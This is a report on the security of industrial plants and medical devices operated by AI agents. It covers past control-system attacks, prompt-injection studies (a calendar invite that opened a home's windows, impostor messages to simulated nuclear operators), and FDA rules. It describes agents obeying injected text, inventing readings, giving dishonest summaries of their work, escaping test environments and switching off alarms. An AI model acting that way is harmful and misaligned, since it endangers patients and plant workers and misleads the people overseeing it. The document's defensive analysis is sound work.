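The physical damage Stuxnet caused is less certain than how its code worked. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated from international inspection reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Up to 10 per cent of centrifuges of this kind could fail in an ordinary year, but these failed within a few months and mostly in one part of the plant. Albright and his co-authors considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, though they could not confirm that Natanz used the type of motor equipment that the malware looked for.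 Iran's president admitted only that an attack had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

The attack on Natanz exposed a weakness that many plants could share. The plant had operators, alarms and automatic protection, but all of them depended on readings that passed through the same controllers. An AI agent monitoring the plant would have received the same false readings and could have reported that all was well. In the diabetes overdose of 2019, an automated system likewise responded correctly to wrong readings. At least one check therefore needs its own sensor and wiring, like the float switch in the water tank.

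### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On December 23, 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors by remotely opening breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect parts of a grid. The attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of each other. The intruders used the same kinds of remote access tools and control software as the companies' own staff, and the companies believed the intruders had obtained genuine login details beforehand. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) bases this account on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organizations. The American investigators could not examine the technical evidence themselves, but the accounts they heard supported one another.

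Opening a breaker is a normal command that maintenance crews need regularly. Because the login was genuine, the equipment would not have flagged either the sender or the command. The harm came from opening so many breakers at once with no operational reason.

The intruders also made recovery harder. They erased computers, disabled devices that linked the substations to the control rooms, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. The operators still had manual control, and E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes how they switched to it. The longest outages lasted about six hours. Manual operation worked here but had not been enough in Maroochy, so owners need to practise it at the scale of a real emergency.

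CISA advised companies to prepare emergency plans on the assumption that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". This is more demanding than planning for a system that has stopped working. Staff who have planned for an AI agent going offline may still have no plan for one that stays online and keeps reversing their corrections.

A second attack came in December 2016, when malware caused a blackout in the Kyiv region. SecurityWeek reported that power returned after just over an hour, but the short blackout made the attack look less dangerous than it was. The industrial security company Dragos later found that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, which detect electrical faults and disconnect equipment before the faults can damage it. If the relays had stopped working, crews hurrying to restore power could have sent it through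 unprotected equipment. Joe Slowik, a researcher at Dragos, concluded that the attackers had hoped for wider outages and physical destruction.

### Triton, 2017

In August 2017 a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut itself down. Investigators from the security company FireEye found that intruders had reached the plant's safety instrumented system and were trying to reprogram it with malware FireEye named Triton. The safety controllers ran copies of their program on several processors at once and compared the results. When the copies no longer matched, the controllers treated the mismatch as a fault and brought the plant to a safe state.

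FireEye thought the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage later. Altering a safety system has no visible effect by itself, but it removes the last protection, so a later fault or command can cause an explosion or a release of toxic gas. The plant lost production, but nobody was hurt.

The controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their program, but the plant had left it in the position that allowed changes. Such a switch is a strong defence because software cannot turn it, but only if staff turn it back after each maintenance job. An AI agent may need to know what the safety system is doing, but it does not need to change that system's program, so it should have no connection that allows such changes.

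### Oldsmar, 2021

*Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, 2021) was the first official account of the events in Oldsmar, Florida. At 8 a.m. on February 5, 2021, someone connected remotely to the plant's computer. This caused no alarm because supervisors often checked the system remotely. At 1:30 p.m., an operator watched a remote user open the controls for sodium hydroxide, or lye, and raise its level. Water plants add a little lye to make water less acidic, but a high concentration burns skin and tissue. The operator immediately restored the setting.

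At a Florida city's water treatment plant, the setpoint for a chemical went from about 100 parts per million to 11,100, according to a sheriff's news conference (Pereira, *Florida city's water treatment system hacked by 'intruder,' investigators say*, 2021). The water itself barely changed. Officials said the chemical would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply, and the plant had alarms for dangerous levels (Idaho National Laboratory, 2025). Al Braithwaite, then the city manager, told reporters that acidity alarms would have alerted staff in time (ASCE, *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments*, 2021).

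For two years, American officials cited Oldsmar as a warning about hackers. Then, in 2023, Braithwaite told a conference that it had been a "non-event" and that the employee praised for catching the change had probably made it himself. The FBI told CyberScoop that it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident (*Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*). *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (Bay News 9, 2023) reports the FBI's comment that it had found no evidence of a cyberattack. Neither FBI statement proves that an employee was at fault, and the sheriff's office still described the case as open.

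WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, had raised the possibility of human error early on. It suggested that someone might have meant to enter 110 or 111 and failed to delete the old zeros. Replacing only the first digit of 100 with 111 produces 11100, the figure that the sheriff gave. That doesn't establish what happened, but it makes a typing error at least as plausible as someone choosing that number to poison the water.

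Who entered the setpoint hardly matters for the design of the plant. The software accepted a value about a hundred times the normal one, and it would have accepted the same value from an intruder, a tired employee or an AI agent that misplaced a digit. A fixed upper limit would have blocked it in all three cases, whereas a stronger password would have stopped only the intruder.

At Oldsmar, an operator also happened to be watching the screen, and the process was slow enough to leave a day or more for correction. An agent's owner can't count on either advantage; an insulin pump, for example, leaves far less time.

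### Poland, December 2025

The attacks in Poland on December 29, 2025, affected many more sites. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The attackers struck in freezing weather and apparently aimed only to destroy.

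At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the devices that let grid companies monitor and control each site remotely. Many of these devices still had their default passwords. The farms kept generating electricity, but nobody could control them remotely. The attackers' access might have let them stop generation too. CERT Polska calculated that even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilized the national grid at that time, so the grid's size and variety also protected it. At the large heat and power plant, security software detected and blocked the data-destroying malware.

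A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes the case, which took more than three months to work out. The attackers switched several controllers to stop mode and set passwords that locked the operators out. The steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The operators responded quickly, and their customers didn't lose heat or electricity.

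Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that morning, and its managers at first assumed one of them had made a mistake. They reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it already knew about the other attacks. Meanwhile the operators had reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, starting while the attackers were still active in the network. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. A plant that sends its logs to a separate machine can recover quickly and still keep the evidence.

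The attackers first broke into a wind farm, and from there they reached a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with its sites. The network was separate from the internet, but its configuration allowed any device on it to contact any other. One of those devices was a controller at the heat and power plant, which again had a default password and was connected to the plant's most important equipment. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack by this route. It found that the same configuration is common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere.

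The plant relied on a network that another company had configured. CERT Polska recommends treating such a network as no safer than the internet unless the plant can check its security, and allowing only the connections that a defined task requires. The IEC 62443 industrial security standards take a similar approach. They divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with shared security needs, and connect the zones only through controlled channels called conduits. An AI agent that reaches a plant over its vendor's private link deserves the same caution, because the plant's owner can rarely see who else is on that link.

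Investigators disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska attributed the attacks to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them, with moderate confidence, to a different group. A plant needs much the same defences in either case.

### AI-written scripts, August 2026

The newest warning is *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in August with CISA, the FBI and two other agencies. Unnamed attackers were searching for Siemens controllers in the United States that owners had left exposed to the internet with old software or weak passwords. The attackers used AI to write scripts that could read and change a controller's memory, and disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. Their targets included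 factories, energy companies and water utilities. The models listed in the warning included safety controllers, the type of equipment that Triton attacked.

The advisory reports no physical damage. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and refining their methods so that they could disrupt plants later. People used AI to write the scripts, and the advisory does not describe an AI agent running an attack by itself. The agencies said that using AI this way dramatically reduced the skill and time an attacker needs. An attacker with AI and published information about common flaws can start with much less than Boden, who needed the contractor's own equipment and years of experience with the system, or Stuxnet's creators, who needed detailed knowledge of a secret plant.

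Most of the recommended defences are familiar, such as taking controllers off the internet, installing security updates, setting passwords and restricting which computers may change a controller's program. The agencies also tell owners to look for signs of intrusion, including activity outside normal hours, changes without a matching work order, and connection patterns that suggest automated scripts rather than human operators. This advice is harder to follow at a plant that uses an AI agent, because the agent's own work could produce all three signs every night.

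The owner might tell the monitoring software to ignore the agent's traffic, which would let an attacker hide by imitating the agent. It would be safer to open a work order for each change the agent makes and raise an alarm at any change without one. An agent that only reads data should have no write access, so that any attempt by a supposed monitoring tool to change a setting is clearly suspicious.

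### Valid commands that did harm

In most of these cases, equipment carried out valid commands from a trusted account, device or network, or from something that appeared to be one. Checking the form of the commands would have stopped very few of them, because operators also have legitimate reasons to open a breaker, stop a controller or change a chemical setpoint.

Checking the sender helps more, and the Polish attacks give some direct evidence. At farms where the operators' computers didn't use the passwords the attackers knew, the attackers failed to get in and those computers survived. They also failed to log in to the smaller heat and power plant's firewall, although they got around it. A radio system that required proof of identity would have made Boden's attacks harder too, unless he had also taken the necessary keys from his employer.

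Identity checks can't catch every harmful command. In Ukraine in 2015 the intruders probably had genuine logins, and at Oldsmar an employee may have mistyped the setpoint. An AI agent's own errors would also pass these checks, so authorization has to take account of what a command would do.

How hard it is to block a harmful command depends on the command. At Oldsmar, a single fixed limit in the software would have been enough. In Ukraine, each breaker command was acceptable on its own, so an enforcement layer would have had to count the breakers one user was opening and block any more past a set limit. In Poland, the command that stopped the controllers would have been right during planned maintenance but was wrong on a winter morning with the turbine running. To tell those situations apart, a check needs accurate data on current conditions, as it does for an insulin dose. At Natanz, the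 attackers had falsified that data.

These are well-known cases, and almost all were deliberate attacks. An employee's wrong command seldom leads to a public investigation, so the cases can't show how often honest mistakes do similar damage. In both Maroochy and Poland, though, staff blamed a contractor's faulty work before they considered an attacker, which suggests that they had seen such faults before. Once a plant has an AI agent, staff will also have to consider whether the agent caused a fault. They can only tell if it has its own account, because even a complete log can't separate its commands from the engineers' if they share a login.

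## What new ways to fail does an AI agent bring?

An AI agent can send a harmful command because it read something a stranger wrote. The stranger needs no password and no connection to the equipment, and the log will correctly show that the command came from the agent.

1. Connected devices rely heavily on recognising trusted senders.
2. An agent that operates a device is one of its trusted senders.
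3. Text that the agent reads can change what it does.
4. A correctly authenticated command may therefore carry out an outsider's intention.

### Does the argument hold?

The record of insulin pumps and industrial controllers mostly supports the claim about trusted senders. Many devices accepted commands from anyone, and the usual fix was to make them check the sender. But some protections, such as the Animas pump's maximum dose, applied regardless of the sender. The claim matters most for a well-secured device, where the agent may be the easiest way in, and matters little for a device that doesn't check senders, because an intruder can command it directly.

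An agent's access determines whether it counts as a trusted sender. An agent that only recommends changes has no account on the controller. If an operator follows its advice and enters a bad setpoint, the log records the change under the operator's login.

Text can steer an AI agent through prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. A programmable logic controller (PLC) can only treat a water level as a number, but a model reading a maintenance note has to work out from the wording whether a sentence is information or an order, and it sometimes gets this wrong. The attacker can type to the model directly, which is called direct injection, or leave the text where the model will find it, such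 as in an email or on a web page, which is called indirect injection. An agent at a waterworks might read suppliers' bulletins, contractors' reports and customers' complaints, all written by outsiders.

The conclusion then follows only if no person or enforcement layer refuses the outsider's command. The intruders in Ukraine in 2015 also used trusted accounts, but they first had to obtain logins and get into the network. A company can shut out such intruders by changing its passwords, but this doesn't stop an injection, because the agent gets the new password too.

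### Windows, lights and a boiler

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested whether an outsider could give instructions to Google's Gemini assistants, which can read a person's email and calendar and control devices at home. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions for the assistant. When the victim asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title and, a little later in the same conversation, opened the apartment's windows. Other invitations made it switch on a boiler or the lights.

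The attacker needed only the victim's email address. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and filmed the results.

Separate tools handled the calendar and the home, but the model could use both, so text from the calendar led it to open the windows. An assistant with access only to the calendar could have deleted appointments but not opened the windows. An agent's risk therefore depends on the combination of what it reads and what it can operate, and an owner who reviews each tool separately could miss that risk.

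Most of the study's 14 scenarios, such as copying emails or starting a video call, had no physical effect. The researchers adapted a method from a car-industry security standard to score each scenario on the worst harm an attack could do and how easy the attack is. They report that 73 per cent of the threats carried a high to critical risk, but their list has 10 of the 14 in that range, which is 71 per cent.

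The scores are the researchers' own judgments, and they are high largely because the attacks were easy. Turning the lights on or off counts as a high risk, though anyone at home can undo it at once. Opening the windows counts as critical because someone might photograph the resident through them, while the danger of burglary alone would have put it one level lower. None of the scenarios reached the level of safety harm that the researchers reserved for threats to life.

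Nassi, Cohen and Yair reported their findings to Google in February 2025. In its full response, on the study's website, Google called the scenarios theoretical, although the researchers had filmed them working. It still treated them as urgent, improving its filters for malicious instructions and suspicious links and requiring users to confirm risky operations, including control of devices. It then reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held. The researchers' own proposed defences also include asking the user. By rescoring the risks, without running a new experiment, they calculated that these defences would reduce them to between very low and medium.

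Asking for confirmation is practical for a window that someone opens twice a day, but much less practical for an insulin pump whose rate changes every few minutes, including at night.

### Five simulated operators in a nuclear control room

A home assistant works alone, but control-room staff check each other's decisions, and designers might hope that a team of agents would too. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a team in a simulated nuclear power plant. Language models played five operators, including a senior operator with final command and a safety adviser who reviewed decisions. In each run, all five used the same model.

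The attackers could affect the plant only by sending messages, for example while posing as a regulator, a manager or an equipment supplier. They could send up to ten messages per session, and after each one they learned something about its effect. The simulator tracked six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core, and an attack succeeded if the plant lost any of them. The result therefore does not depend on a language model or a person judging the operators' behavior from the conversation.

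For the main comparison, the researchers replayed the same 149 recorded sessions against four models. They also tested two of the models in a larger run, in which an attacking model wrote new messages in response to what happened.

| Model | Replayed sessions that succeeded | Fresh attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 11.4% | not tested |
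| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | not tested |

The fresh attacks did far better than the replayed ones, and they reversed the ranking of the two models. The researchers had filtered the recorded sessions, so the two columns differ in more than the attacker's ability to adapt. But a real attacker would adapt, so an owner who chose a model by its replay score might choose the more vulnerable one.

Fifty of the replayed sessions, about a third, defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have largely different weaknesses. They suggest that a panel of different models, each able to veto an action, could in principle have stopped all of these attacks.

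The results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If each model failed at random, at its own measured rate, about 55 sessions would defeat at least one model and almost none would defeat all four, which is close to what happened. Each model also faced each session only once, so nobody knows whether it would fail in the same sessions again. Some differences between the models may be real. Gemma lost 7 of the 18 sessions in which the attacker tried to suppress a pressure alarm, while GPT-5.4-mini lost one. But these samples are small, and an attacker who knew about the panel could write messages aimed at all the models in it.

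The researchers also tried adding ten guardrails, including a rule that two operators must agree on high-impact actions. These cut the success rate against GPT-5.4-mini from 27.1 to 20.2 per cent. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 36.4 to 38.5 per cent, but with about 287 sessions in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

The safety adviser made a bigger difference. With the plant running normally and every guardrail on, adding the adviser cut the impostors' success rate against GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8 to 1.4 per cent. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent. With 72 sessions in each group, the drop is convincing, but the rise could be due to chance. In the logs, Claude Haiku 4.5 as adviser approved many of the impostors' requests that GPT-5.4-mini vetoed, which may explain why it failed to help. A reviewer that runs on the same model as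 the operators may be fooled by the same deception.

These rates do not predict how often a real plant would have an accident, because every session included an attacker. The plant was also an abstract text simulation with 14 changing values, so it tested how operators handle messages rather than reactor physics. Fixed rules stood in for the human who approves high-impact actions, and a real supervisor might be stricter than those rules or easier to fool. All four models were small, and their makers offer stronger ones.

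### Errors that need no attacker

An agent can also send a wrong command when nobody is trying to mislead it.

An AI agent can invent information. The model that ran the experimental greenhouse cited historical data that it had never received. Newer models do this less, at least when they report on their own work. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card (a developer's account of its safety tests) for Claude Fable 5, gives a rate of 4.6 per cent for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate may not apply to shift reports, since the test concerned code, but if 4.6 per cent of them were false, an operator who read 20 a day would see about one false report daily. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a closely related test of how the model behaves when its search tool is broken. An agent with a failed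 level sensor is in the same position, and it should report that it has no reading. An operator can guard against invented readings by checking the sensor's own display instead of relying on the agent's report.

Units are another source of error. Suppose a child weighs 20 kilograms, and a referral letter gives this as 44 pounds. An agent that reads the 44 as kilograms will calculate a dose 2.2 times too large. That dose would be normal for an older child, so a pump that checks only whether the dose is within the permitted range would deliver it. Clinicians make this mistake too, but a nurse who can see the child may notice that she doesn't weigh 44 kilograms, while an agent that works from the records can't.

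An agent's ability to judge context is harder to test than its arithmetic. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology exercise, where it cited research that was only superficially relevant and misjudged which technical details mattered. Experts in that exercise could review the model's work before anyone acted on it, but an agent that misjudges which of forty alarms matters may act before anyone can review its decision.

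An agent's behaviour can also change when its developer updates the model, even if the owner changes nothing. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that this model differs from earlier ones in several respects, including how it handles approvals and instructions written for its predecessors. It also gives advice for when the model ends its turn before finishing the work. In office work that wastes time, but in a plant an agent might open one valve and stop before closing another. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that OpenAI's newest model writes more concisely by default, and that the company suggests revisiting old instructions to be concise. If an owner left such an instruction in place, the agent's handover notes might become too short to be useful. Neither guide is about equipment or describes an accident, but they show that an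 owner can't assume tests of an earlier model still apply after an update.

The most worrying errors are actions that go beyond the task. Alignment risk is the risk that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's view that this risk was very low for Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. In November, the company rated the risk from the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 as low rather than very low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. Reuters reported in December that both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems.

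Those incidents began in tests rather than in ordinary work, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent in a waterworks would exceed its limits. They show that a boundary can fail even when specialists set it up and watch it. An agent told to keep production running might switch off an alarm that keeps interrupting the process. The command would be authentic, and no outsider would be involved.

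### How well do newer models resist injection?

In August 2025 the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (reposted in Willison, 2025). A reasonable objection is that models have improved much since then, and that the Gemini study and NRT-Bench used old or small models.

Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection test by an outside company, Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied, adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8. In July OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models scored too close to the maximum on commonly used robustness tests for the tests to be informative. The company therefore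 trained a model, GPT-Red, to find new attacks.

Direct injection now rarely works in developers' tests, but indirect injection, the type that opened the windows, still succeeds noticeably often. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update of October 7, in which 0.01 per cent of direct attacks and 2.87 per cent of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-6 Sol. A month earlier, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German consultancy ctsd, reported failure rates on indirect attacks of 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 4.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The models can be ranked by these figures only if the tests were the same.

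An agent's vulnerability to attack can depend more on its setting than on its model. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. Published rates for coding or web browsing are therefore not a reliable guide to the risk for an agent that reads alarms and work orders.

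### What rate would be low enough for an actuator?

An attacker can keep sending messages, so the chance that at least one succeeds grows with each attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87 per cent, an attacker would have an even chance after 24 attempts and a 95 per cent chance after 100.

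The formula overstates the danger somewhat because real attempts are not independent. At 17.8 per cent per attempt, it predicts that success against Claude Opus 4.6 would be practically certain well before the 200th attempt, but the measured success rate was 78.6 per cent. Attacks evidently succeed quickly in some situations and fail every time in others.

The acceptable success rate for attacks depends on what the actuator can do. For a garden sprinkler, 3 per cent may be fine, since a successful attack wastes some water. For an insulin pump that would deliver any dose the agent requested, the rate would have to be far lower. Suppose a manufacturer accepts a one-in-a-million chance per year that a prompt injection kills a given patient, and an attacker makes 100 attempts on that patient in a year. If any success could be fatal, no more than one attempt in 100 million may succeed, and GPT-6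 Sol's rate is almost three million times that limit.

Testing could not establish such a low rate either. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attempt in 100 million succeeds, the manufacturer would need about 300 million attempts without a success. Even those attempts would cover only the kinds of attack its testers had thought of.

Most patients would never face an attacker, so the real risk is much smaller than this example suggests. But the reassuring record of pumps and pacemakers comes from devices where an attacker usually had to approach each victim in person. An attacker in another country can send the same text to thousands of agents, and if it works on one, it may work on most of them because they may all run the same model.

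If the pump itself blocks dangerous doses, whatever the agent requests, the model's failure rate would not have to be anywhere near as low as one in 100 million. A successful prompt injection could still disturb the patient's blood sugar, but it could no longer cause a fatal overdose.

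## What does the FDA require, and would it cover an AI agent?

A manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission to sell an insulin pump or a pacemaker in the United States, so the agency is well placed to demand that these devices block dangerous commands. Some of its demands are legally binding because Congress has passed a statute that sets security duties for connected devices. The rest are recommendations, which are far more detailed, but a manufacturer may meet the law in another way.

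Both apply to the company that sells the device, but the AI agent that operates it may come from another company, the hospital or the patient.

### Legal duties and recommendations

Congress added section 524B to the main US law on drugs and medical devices in December 2022, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025). The section covers "cyber devices", which are medical devices that can connect to the internet, could be vulnerable to attack, and contain software that the manufacturer validated, installed or authorized.

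The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly in its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). A Bluetooth radio counts, and so do a USB port that a technician uses for a few minutes and the magnetic link between an implant and its programmer. A manufacturer can't avoid the law by arguing that nobody was supposed to connect the device. The law therefore covers almost any modern pump or pacemaker.

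One legal duty is to supply a software bill of materials, a list of every software component in the device, including those the manufacturer bought or took from open-source projects. The table lists the legal duties alongside some of the FDA's recommendations.

| Subject | The law requires | The FDA also recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found after sale | A plan to find and address them in a reasonable time, and to coordinate their disclosure | Named staff and regular security tests |
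| Patches | A regular, justified cycle, and faster release for critical flaws | Records of how long patches take to reach devices in use |
| Components | A software bill of materials | The date when support for each component ends |
| Design | Processes that give reasonable assurance of security | A threat model, access controls and evidence that they work |

A manufacturer that fails to meet the design and patching requirements commits a prohibited act under the same statute. The FDA can also keep a device off the market. In one of the FDA's examples, a company applies to sell nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly identified threat. The agency would probably reject the application if the company couldn't show that the alarms would still be reliable.

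The law has two large gaps. Its duties begin when a manufacturer applies for permission to sell or change a device, so they don't cover a pump that went on sale in 2015 and hasn't changed since. Manufacturers also only have to make patches available, not ensure they are installed. Abbott released a firmware patch for its pacemakers in 2017, and two years later only about a quarter of the eligible devices had it.

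### Threat models and access controls

The current guidance dates from February 3, 2026 and replaced the June 2025 version. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the revision as a minor update that aligned the text with new quality management rules.

Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could misuse a system and what would stop them. For an infusion pump on a hospital network, the manufacturer would map every connection, including those to the update server and other devices on the ward, then work out what an intruder could do at each one and choose a defence. The FDA suggests assuming that an adversary already controls the hospital's network and can alter, block or repeat messages.

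The manufacturer of an agent would have to make an even more pessimistic assumption, that an adversary wrote some of what the agent reads. A pump can reject an altered message if the cryptographic check fails, but a malicious sentence in a genuine referral letter passes every such check.

The FDA asks manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a flaw rather than estimate the probability of an attack, because past incidents are a poor guide to future ones, as they were for Abbott's pacemakers. If a hired tester managed to exploit a flaw, the manufacturer should expect that attackers will find it easier to exploit as the device ages.

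The recommended access controls follow the principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. If only clinicians may change the drug dose, someone who steals a patient's login should not be able to change it. The device should block anything its designers have not explicitly allowed, and sessions should end automatically after a set time. Under these controls, a manufacturer could give an agent its own role, with permission to read glucose values and request small corrections but not to change the maximum dose.

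Two less prominent recommendations would do more to limit the harm from an agent's mistakes. The FDA notes that cryptography can show that data arrived unaltered but not that it is valid, and recommends that devices check, where appropriate, that incoming values are within safe limits. It also recommends requiring a physical signal of intent, such as pressing a switch, where an unauthenticated command could cause harm. An agent whose account lets it send commands to a pump still couldn't press a switch on it.

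Manufacturers should also describe how an attack might harm many patients at once, for example by restarting every bedside monitor on a ward. The FDA includes cases where the compromised software is not a medical device but can affect one. An agent that serves a whole ward fits that description, and the same analysis would be useful for errors the agent makes without being attacked.

The guidance's rules for changes to existing devices fit agents badly. A manufacturer can send the FDA less security documentation if a change is unlikely to affect security. The FDA's examples include a new algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. Replacing an agent's AI model could appear to qualify, even though the new model can be easier to manipulate than the old one.

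### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

How quickly a manufacturer has to fix a flaw depends on how dangerous it is. Under the FDA's separate guidance for devices already in use, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), manufacturers assess how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt. The risk is controlled if existing protections keep the remaining danger acceptably low, and uncontrolled if they don't. Section 524B requires a patch as soon as possible for a critical flaw that could cause uncontrolled risk, while less serious flaws can wait for the next regular update.

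The 2016 guidance also gives manufacturers a reason to act quickly. The FDA does not intend to enforce one of its reporting rules for an uncontrolled risk if the company warns its customers within 30 days and distributes a fix within 60. The company must also belong to a group that shares security information, and the flaw must not be known to have caused a death or serious injury.

A dose limit can change a flaw's risk from uncontrolled to controlled. Suppose a pump accepts commands from a stranger's remote control. If the stranger could empty the whole reservoir into the patient, the risk is uncontrolled. But if the pump can deliver only a small dose each hour, the same flaw might cause a few hours of low blood sugar, and the manufacturer could argue that the risk is controlled. It would still have to fix the flaw, but it would have more time to test the patch.

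If prompt injection could make an agent deliver a fatal overdose, the agent would have a critical flaw under any sensible reading of the law, and its manufacturer would have to address it as soon as possible. No patch available today removes this weakness, though developers can lower the success rate of attacks. The manufacturer's realistic option is to limit the harm with an enforcement layer that blocks dangerous doses whatever the agent requests.

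### Can patching keep pace?

Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that companies and researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of the flaws, but at that rate the number of exploited flaws would rise from fewer than 700 for 2025 to about 1,400 for 2026.

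These figures cover software of every kind, and most of it is not in any medical device. The manufacturer still has to find out which flaws affect its products. If one recorded flaw in a thousand concerned a component of a certain pump, the manufacturer would have had about 100 flaws to assess by mid-November, or roughly two a week, compared with less than one a week in 2025. The software bill of materials quickly shows whether the pump contains the component, but working out whether the flaw could hurt a patient takes longer.

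Fixing flaws is slower than finding them, even for ordinary software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while another 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers. Some of those reports were probably recent, so the final share of fixes should be higher.

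Before releasing a patch for a pump, a medical manufacturer must also confirm that the pump still delivers the right dose. A failed update can be more dangerous than the flaw, as it was for some pacemaker patients. AI can help find flaws and write patches, but it doesn't shorten a patient's wait for a clinic appointment to have a patch installed.

Patching alone is therefore unlikely to keep pace. The FDA recommends releasing security patches separately from new features, which should make each patch smaller and easier to test. It also advises designers to isolate critical functions so that they keep working if an attacker compromises another part of the device. More of the patches for a pump built this way can safely wait, because a flaw in its display or network software doesn't give anyone control of the dose.

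### Cryptography in a ten-year-old device

A pump uses cryptography to check that a command came from its own controller and that an update came from its manufacturer. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum cryptography standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

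Nobody outside a small group can yet tell whether any medical device depends on the weakened algorithms. A software bill of materials lists components and versions, but not necessarily the algorithms the device uses. The FDA may be able to find out before hospitals can, because it asks manufacturers to describe the cryptography on each communication path when they apply.

The FDA recommends algorithms that experts expect to stay strong throughout the device's service life, which can be ten years or more for an implant. The December announcement shows that such expectations can prove wrong without warning. Manufacturers should therefore design devices so that an update can replace the algorithms.

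That is hard, partly because post-quantum methods generally use longer keys or signatures, and an old implant may have too little memory for them. The FDA advises manufacturers to leave spare storage and processing power for future updates. If the weakened algorithm also verifies updates, an attacker might be able to forge one, and the manufacturer would need some other trustworthy way to deliver the replacement.

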